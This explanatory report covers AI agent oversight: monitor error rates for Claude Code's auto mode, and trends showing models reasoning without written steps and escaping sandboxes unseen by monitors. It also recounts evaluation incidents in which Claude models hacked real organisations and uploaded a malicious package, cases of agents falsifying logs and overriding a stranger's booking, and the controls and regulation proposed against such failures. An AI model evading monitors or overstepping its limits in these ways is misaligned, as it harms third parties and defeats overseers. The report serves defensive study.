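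Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor that many people now use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether a command may run. Read-only commands and edits to files within the project skip the check.

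The monitor works in two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it objects, the same model looks at the command again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 of its employees' real commands, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Good commands blocked | Real overreach allowed | Artificial leaks allowed |
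|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of the quick filter's alarms are real. Adding the second stage raises that share to about 17% but lets more dangerous commands through. The miss rate, also 17%, comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

False alarms do little harm here because a person rarely has to deal with them. When the monitor blocks a command, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. The same error rates would be much more of a nuisance if each alarm interrupted an engineer.

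In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the monitor worse at catching overreach. Withholding the explanations is also a useful precaution given the Hugging Face investigation, where the AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents whose reasoning they read.

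Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor may be worse than a person who reviews every command carefully, but few people do so. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor stopped 89% of the same ones. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests stopped only about 5%. The testers all worked in an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

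Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. A model graded the sessions, and users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

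Results of attacks on the monitor are harder to interpret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with planted instructions succeeded while the monitor was on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the test mostly shows that the models themselves were hard to hijack.

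An outside test produced much worse figures. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond the user's permission, and it blocked about 20% of acceptable ones. The testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much damage an action could do. Some of the 142 actions never reached the monitor because the system lets them through automatically, but the monitor still missed 70% of those it checked.

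The 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the scenarios were meant to be difficult and the monitor performs worst when permission is unclear. A company whose staff give agents brief, vague instructions should expect more misses than Anthropic measured. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it changes important systems.

### Reasoning that no longer appears on the page

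These figures describe particular models at a particular time. Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning, which is useful only if the agent needs to write down its plans, or at least tends to. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring this reasoning a promising but possibly fragile opportunity, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

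In May 2026 Taylor and colleagues followed this up with *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. Written reasoning was then the most informative source for monitors, but models might come to need it less, and future designs might store memories in a form that people cannot read. The experts disagreed about whether models would switch from reasoning in text to reasoning in internal numbers. Reading only an agent's actions provides a minimum of oversight and works best when a harmful action is plainly incriminating. Methods that examine the inside of a model were not yet mature enough to make up for any loss of oversight.

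Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, gives the main results:

- **Unwritten reasoning.** Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The most that any earlier model in the tests had managed was about six minutes.
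- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without instructions.
- **Getting past a monitor.** In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

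The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part, so at most about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The increase from 15% combines changes in how well models escape and how well they avoid notice. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

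The result on unwritten reasoning may matter most for monitors. A monitor can read a harmful plan if the model has to work it out in writing. But if the model can do the equivalent of 40 minutes' work without writing anything, many simple plans will leave no trace in its written reasoning. Judging by METR's experiment with hidden reasoning, monitors would probably get worse at catching sandbagging before they got worse at catching reward hacking. The Claude Code monitor never sees the agent's reasoning, so it would not be directly affected, but it depends entirely on recognising dangerous actions.

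OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. The researchers studied how different stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without written steps and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains. Models became better at reasoning without written steps as they became better at predicting text in their initial training. Researchers usually measure prediction by perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Some changes to a model's design also helped it reason without writing.

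A model's control over its written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still found this control to be low in all the leading models, and presented the weakness as reassuring. The November study describes both abilities as imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor, but predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

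Developers could avoid some kinds of training, but they are very unlikely to stop improving their models' predictions, which is one of the main ways to make models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking better prediction (lower perplexity) to chains of thought that are harder to monitor, and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then see roughly how much harder a new model might be to monitor.

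Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning helps a reader predict its answer. The method does not use a monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to get past one. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it also helped with models that did not have this problem. It is not yet known whether the method works on a frontier model that can do most of a task without writing anything down.

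A company might not notice if its monitor got worse. If the catch rate in the opening example fell from 90% to 60%, the monitor would miss 300 more bad transcripts in every million. Alarms would fall by only 0.6%, from 50,850 to 50,550, which would look like ordinary variation. To detect such a drop, the company would have to keep testing the monitor on new, known bad cases, especially after giving its agents a new model. Even then, the results could be too favourable, because UK AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

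## What controls on the whole system add

A company may not notice its monitor getting worse, so it needs other controls to limit the damage. Recent experiments suggest that it can't rely on models that behave well individually to behave well together, which would mean it needs more of these controls.

### Well-behaved models in a team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In the team, one agent managed the project and eight wrote code. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

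No program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated only those 27 would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in return for savings, and teams usually accepted more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

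The second job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behavior is therefore hard to predict from tests of a single agent or from the team's record on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. On average, an agent noticed the harm in about 27% of team runs. Coders mostly kept to their own parts of the program. That is reasonable for an agent told to write one part, but it often left nobody checking the whole program.

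On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not assign them, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news job, they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance.

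The team's structure was something the researchers did control:

| Change | Gain over the ordinary team, sepsis (points) | Gain, news (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Write a safety document for all the agents | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Use both the document and the safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Use a single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

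Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. The safety lead could change any file, and this authority seems to have mattered more than another round of checking. The document made coders more cautious but did not make them test more. These gains had a drawback, because a cautious sepsis program also treats more people who don't need treatment. All five models came from Anthropic.

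Unlike the nine agents, which shared a goal, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different person and had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The paper compares these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, while the coordinator achieved 64%. In the clinic, when facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, the team found a place for the patient and rebooked whoever had to move in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

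The causes differed. When groups sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the booking, but that agent had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

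The remedies that worked also varied by setting. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 bookings, compared with 46% for simply trying again. Letting only one lead agent check out fixed 47%, barely more than retrying, although a lead helped a great deal with the computing budget. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70% to 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. A company therefore has to find out how its own system fails before it can choose a remedy. Agents that meet in a shared workspace may have no common owner who could impose one.

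### The model's fault and the environment's

Real incidents involve both kinds of fault. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's network. The instructions described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could search, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

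The company's first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents then known as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also misbehaved:

- When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1%. The comparison is uneven, because only the copies had a direct question to answer, but it suggests that the model could read the evidence and had talked itself out of it.
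- Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might be, and carried on anyway. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.
- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the test covered it. In replays it engaged with the company's website 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a note from the operator to zero.

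Changing one part at a time helps to separate the model's faults from the environment's. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened, whichever model was used, if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In a simulated version with misleading conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Opus 5 in 31%. A better model would have made an incident less likely, but only isolation would have prevented incidents by this route. When isolation fails, as it did before the Hugging Face attack, the model's behaviour matters a great deal.

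Instructions were a weak substitute for a barrier such as a blocked network connection, which doesn't weaken as the conversation goes on. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

### Controls in daily use

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A fuller set of controls takes continuing work by people as well as software:

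- Give the agent only the permissions its task needs, and enforce them outside the agent. The place of enforcement matters. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that it determines which operations a check can see and which effects it can block. A check on an agent's tool calls may not see what a program does once the agent has started it.
- Require approval before irreversible acts. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount how an Australian asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. It cancelled the booking of the person at the front. The user told it to undo this at once, but it couldn't.
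- Separate duties, so that no agent can complete a harmful action alone. In *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. In one arrangement, the agent that builds a program cannot run it, and the agent that runs it cannot change it.
- Keep records that the agent cannot alter. A separate system can store each entry with a fingerprint calculated from the earlier ones, so that any later change shows. Without this, investigators may be reading a record that the agent has falsified, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.
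- Verify important facts independently of the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated. Without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning is not always better, because the monitor caught another model's incident only through its reasoning.
- Control changes. Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Each one needed a new certification before it could return to use.
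- Send alarms to a named person with the authority to act. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in May, but nobody grasped the wider risk until security monitoring led to an investigation in July.
- Test the way to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end it. The command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and broke into an outside system instead.
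- Review incidents, including the search that found them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. METR is carrying out an independent investigation.

Stopping an agent also requires someone who can take over its work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) warns that hospital staff may lose skills they leave to a model, which would make it hard to switch the model off when it deteriorates. The paper recommends that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI, and that hospitals decide in advance who must find the cause of a problem.

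### One invoice and four checks

Suppose the web shop uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The shop has ordered boxes for $4,800, and the boxes have arrived. A criminal who has broken into the supplier's email sends the shop the genuine invoice with the bank details changed, and the agent proposes to pay it.

If a model judge is the only check, it compares the proposed payment with the invoice and approves it because the amount, reference and account all match. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) illustrates this reasoning with a genuine electricity bill, which a judge should let the agent pay because the user asked for it and the details match the bill. The details would also match a forged bill, so this comparison can't detect a forgery.

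The next check is a spending limit. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. The forged invoice is for just under $5,000, so it goes through. But the monthly limit means the criminal could collect at most five such payments a month, and fewer if genuine bills had used part of the allowance.

A program then compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. Accountants call this a three-way match, and *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes it as a test task for agents. This payment passes because the shop ordered and received the boxes. The program would stop it only if it also compared the bank account with the one in the shop's supplier records, and if the agent could not edit those records.

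Finally, a second approver sees that the account is new and phones the supplier on a number already on file, because the number on the forged invoice might reach the criminal. The supplier knows nothing about a new account, so the payment stops. An approver who reads only the agent's summary adds very little protection. The approval also has to cover this exact payment. In *Provable Compliance*, a payment file that needs two approvers goes ahead only if both have approved the same digital fingerprint of the file, so nobody can swap the account number afterwards.

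The same four checks do better or worse against other bad payments:

| Bad payment | Model judge | Spending limit | Three-way match | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real order, criminal's bank account | Misses it | Caps repeated losses | Misses it | Stops it after phoning the supplier |
| $4,800 for goods nobody ordered | May miss it | Caps repeated losses | Stops it | May stop it |
| $480 bill paid as $48,000 | Probably stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Probably stops it |
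| Same invoice sent twice | Misses it without past records | Caps repeated losses | Stops it if the first payment closed the order | May stop it |
| Goods an employee ordered for personal use | May notice an odd purchase | Caps repeated losses | Misses it | Stops it only by questioning the order |

The model judge is still useful, because no fixed rule covers every odd purchase. It may flag a television bought by a shoe shop, which has no obvious need for one. But it is a poor final check against forgery, because the document alone doesn't show whether it is genuine.

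### Governing actions instead of agents

Several proposals from 2026 start from this point and govern what an agent does, leaving it free to reason as it likes. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, compares this with the way institutions govern doctors. A pharmacist doesn't inspect a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions. Applied to the invoice, the design would work like this:

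1. The agent declares that it wants to pay $4,800 to a particular account. A central hub gives this request a unique identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each independent source. The purchasing system confirms the order, the warehouse confirms the delivery and the supplier register confirms the bank account. Every statement carries the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another payment.
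3. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. It refuses the payment unless the rule permits it.
4. The hub makes the payment itself or issues a permit for this payment only, and adds the decision to a log in which later changes would show.

The forged invoice fails at the second step because the supplier register does not confirm the criminal's account. The agent cannot forge that confirmation because it doesn't have the register's signing key. But a signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true, so the design fails if the criminal has already persuaded someone to update the register. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate. The design is a proof of concept, and there is no evidence from large-scale use.

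Unlike an overseer model, these designs apply fixed rules. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines a check that allows, denies or escalates each action, always gives the same answer to the same inputs, and denies the action if the policy is unavailable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that if every action passes through a correctly built gate of this kind, nothing the model writes can make a forbidden action happen. Text hidden in an invoice might cause an overseer model to rate the supplier as trustworthy, but it can't raise the spending limit the gate enforces. The proof does not guarantee that the model will behave well within the rules.

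These checks can also be fast. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an existing system that typically decided in 53 milliseconds and blocked all 879 attempted attacks. But the system was enforcing a restrictive policy, and a check can always block more attacks by also refusing more legitimate work.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes the more theoretical argument that every system has a set of things it can do and a set of things its rules cover, and that the two rarely match. For example, a company might filter an agent's emails for sensitive data but not its web browsing. The agent could then leak customer records by putting them into a web address. McCann wants agents to act only by submitting structured requests to a single gate, so that the rules cover everything they can do.

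McCann supports this with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour will comply with a given policy. A gate avoids this problem because it checks a request, such as "pay $4,800 to this account", rather than the program that produced it. Like the undecidability result about towers of supervisors, the theorem rules out a perfect checker but not a useful one. The gate's certainty is also limited to simpler questions, such as whether an account is on the list, and it cannot determine whether the account belongs to a thief.

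### Lu and Bengio's layers

Lu and Bengio combine gates with an overseer model. They sort the failures in the 2026 incidents into ten types and assign two mainly to the model, five to the system and three to both. The model-level types are deception and gaming the task, while the system-level ones include weak isolation and poor monitoring. Their architecture has controls for each:

- A supervisory model, the Predictor, estimates the likely consequences of a proposed action. It has no goals to pursue in the world, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions.
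- The software around the agent controls its tools, permissions and network connections. Before an important action, it combines the Predictor's estimate with independent checks. It can then allow the action, ask for a new plan, call a person or fall back on something safer.
- A silent monitor receives a copy of the agent's activity through a one-way channel. It reports to people separately, so the agent has less chance to detect it or influence it.
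- A store of evidence links actions, warnings, decisions and outcomes, so that investigators can learn from them. Lu and Bengio want countries to share such evidence in a common form, because no single organisation sees enough failures.

The Predictor would be trained on data that presents claims as things people have said, not as facts. Given the forged invoice, it should conclude that someone has stated a new bank account, and separately estimate whether the account is the supplier's. This is a sensible way to build an overseer, and it addresses the concern that an overseer might have its own aims. The Predictor could still make mistakes, so the other layers matter. Lu and Bengio propose a design but report no experiment, so the extent to which its layers would fail together is unknown.

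### Open-ended work, bad rules and tired approvers

Fixed rules suit payments better than open-ended work. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. A model judge rated proposals from teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents as less ethical than those from a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's, by the same judge's ratings. A gate could check that the ethics lead had approved a proposal, but not whether the proposal was ethical. For work like this, controls can only limit what happens after the proposal is written, for instance by requiring a person to read it before it goes to the client.

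Even measurable goals can conflict, and somebody then has to decide which one to relax, because no gate can make that decision. For example, a hospital could refuse to install any sepsis program that misses more than 5% of cases. If it also enforced the $1,000 limit, it would reject every program, because none can meet both conditions.

A gate can also enforce a bad rule perfectly, as McCann concedes. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice. The agent's written procedure required the purchasing department to review only invoices of $50,000 or more, but the company had since lowered the threshold to $25,000. The invoice matched the purchase order, so the agent treated the check as passed. The supplier's record was flagged for that review, but the procedure didn't include checking for the flag. A program that followed the same procedure flawlessly would have made the same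 mistake. The remedy is change control, with someone responsible for updating the agent's instructions whenever the policy changes.

The most practical objection to approvals is that they slow the work and wear out the approvers. Suppose a larger company receives 4,000 invoices a month. At three minutes each, approving them all takes 200 hours, more than one full-time job. If a person reviews only invoices with new or changed bank accounts and those above $5,000, there might be 200. The approver could spend 15 minutes on each, enough to phone the supplier, and finish in 50 hours. Spending limits and automatic matching would have to cover the other 3,800. Salfeld-Nebgen likewise expects collecting evidence to be worthwhile for high-stakes actions but often not for routine ones.

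What people are asked to approve matters, as well as how often they are asked. Anthropic now reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to the website Hyrax, which infers that programmers read plans carefully and click through requests. The difference suggests asking people for a few substantial decisions instead of many small ones, although plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Fewer requests would not guarantee careful review, though. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's automated monitors had flagged some faulty training environments, and human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

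## Do rules about procedures and organisations work?

A company can have people review its monitors' warnings and still miss the ones that matter, as Anthropic's reviewers did before the 2026 incidents. Lawmakers can require such procedures, but it is hard to say whether this would make AI companies safer, because nearly all the evidence comes from other industries, such as food, chemicals and aircraft.

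### Requiring a plan

Suppose a regulator wants to stop web shops' agents from wrongly refusing refunds. It could prescribe a method, such as having a second model check every refusal. It could set a result, such as no more than one wrongful refusal in 1,000. Or it could require each shop to work out how its agent might harm customers, write a plan to prevent this, follow the plan and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give the third approach its name and explain when it is likely to be the best choice:

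| | Similar firms, stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Prescribe a method or a result | Set a result |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Prescribe a method | Require planning |

AI oversight mostly belongs in the bottom right, because a hospital and a web shop use agents for very different work and nobody can directly count the harmful actions a monitor missed.

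Food safety has similar problems, because plants vary widely and inspectors cannot see or smell most bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called HACCP, short for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. It works like this:

1. The plant lists what could go wrong at each stage and how likely it is.
2. It finds the critical control points, the stages at which it can remove or reduce a hazard.
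3. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature.
4. It checks the limits at set intervals and records the results.
5. If a limit is breached, it fixes the cause and keeps the affected food off the market.
6. It evaluates whether the plan works.

For the web shop, one hazard is that the agent emails one customer's records to another. The critical control point is just before the agent sends the email, and the limit could be that no message contains another customer's data.

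Some laws require firms to make a plan but not to carry it out. Massachusetts, for example, made firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals plan how to use less. Coglianese and Lazer think this can be enough when a good plan also saves the firm money. Otherwise the regulator has to make firms both write plans and follow them. A web shop has its own reasons to stop an agent deleting its customer database, but less reason to pay for controls that mainly protect other people's systems. A duty to plan would therefore probably achieve little by itself against attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

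### The case for using it on AI

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules to be the main form of regulation. A ban on using data about race, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and could prevent its developer from checking for discrimination. They compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore but protects people only while someone is holding it.

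Coglianese and Crum would still use fixed rules for well-understood dangers. A law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. For everything else, a firm would have to look for possible harms, test for them and keep watching after release. Coglianese and Crum suggest deciding which uses need such duties by first asking whether a person doing the same task would be regulated. A system with a bad record could be monitored more often, or its maker might need the regulator's approval for its plan.

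A regulator that knows too little to prescribe a method may also know too little to recognise a bad plan, as Coglianese and Lazer accept. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms can produce the required documents while treating the process as a formality, and want regulators or outside auditors to check them.

### What happened in food and chemicals

The first years of HACCP support this warning. In 2000–01 the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plant had not finished analysing its hazards. USDA inspectors were present at every plant, but many lacked the expertise to judge a HACCP plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

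Another agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), inspected fish processors once a year and looked at only one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could check only paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that violated them.

Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella was about 10% to 60% less common than before HACCP, depending on the type of meat, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons over time do not control for other causes.

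The best-designed study, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), compared changes in pollution at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in US states with and without planning laws for toxic chemicals. Fourteen states adopted such laws in the 1990s. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. Bennear's earlier work on the same laws found an extra reduction of nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar facilities elsewhere, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

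The benefit seems to have lasted about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or managers may have lost interest. A planning duty for AI could help for longer because each new model brings new hazards, but only if companies redo the analysis instead of just changing its date.

Plants report their own releases, which complicates any such study. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. AI incident reports pose the same problem. Anthropic found its fourth incident only after searching far more transcripts, so a company that reports more incidents may just be looking harder.

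Coglianese and Nash also describe three weaker or less clear results:

- Some manufacturers required their suppliers to adopt environmental management systems. In a survey of 3,200 facilities, managers under such requirements reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but no significant difference in other areas.
- About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary government programme and reduced their environmental impact. Many of the improvements dated from before the programme began.
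- Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved after the government set a public goal, but inspections and enforcement seem to have played a major part.

They conclude that these methods deserve more use but are not reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. Managers' attitudes may explain some of the successes, since a company whose managers care about pollution is more likely to adopt a management system and also more likely to pollute less without one. A law can require a management system much more easily than it can make managers care about pollution.

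### Approving the maker instead of the product

A regulator could go further and approve a trustworthy company, then examine its products less closely. The FDA tried this with medical software, which changes too often for a full review of every version. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, for a pilot of software precertification. The FDA would assess a company's culture and its record in areas such as patient safety and cybersecurity. Companies that did well would get shorter product reviews, and the FDA would monitor how their products performed in use.

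The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that precertifying companies was not practical under existing law and that a new system would need legislation. The agency still had to review devices in the usual way and could try the method on only a few products, so the pilot provides little evidence on whether precertified companies make safer software. Its fairly narrow lesson for AI is that a regulator needs explicit legal powers before it can rely on assessments of a company. The method may also work less well for AI, because a developer's good record with earlier models may not carry over to a new one that behaves in ways the developer didn't expect.

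Aviation has a much longer record of trusting companies to check their own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. This arrangement failed to stop a dangerous design on the 737 MAX, in which software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

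A committee of the US House of Representatives found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a result Boeing considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but the FAA itself did not. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without key FAA officials knowing.

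Much of this applies to AI. A frontier developer's safety staff also depend on their employer for pay and information, and a developer can give an agent new powers after completing the risk assessment. But the case does not show that delegation usually fails, because flying became extremely safe during the decades in which the FAA delegated certification work. The FAA also had detailed design standards and a long record of accidents to learn from. AI regulators have neither, so delegating the approval of AI models would probably be riskier. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

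### What the law requires in December 2026

No law yet in force requires a company to show that its overseer models work. The main rules and proposals in the EU, California and the US Congress are as follows:

| Rule | Mainly applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Systems, and the organisations that supply or use them | Adopted, but delayed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
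| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models and their developers | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Frontier models and developers | Proposals in the US Congress |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are the closest to management-based regulation. Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" of finding, assessing and reducing risks throughout a system's life. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for testing and reporting incidents, and to set out who is responsible for what. When the law was still a draft, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) proposed also requiring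 providers to evaluate whether their risk management works.

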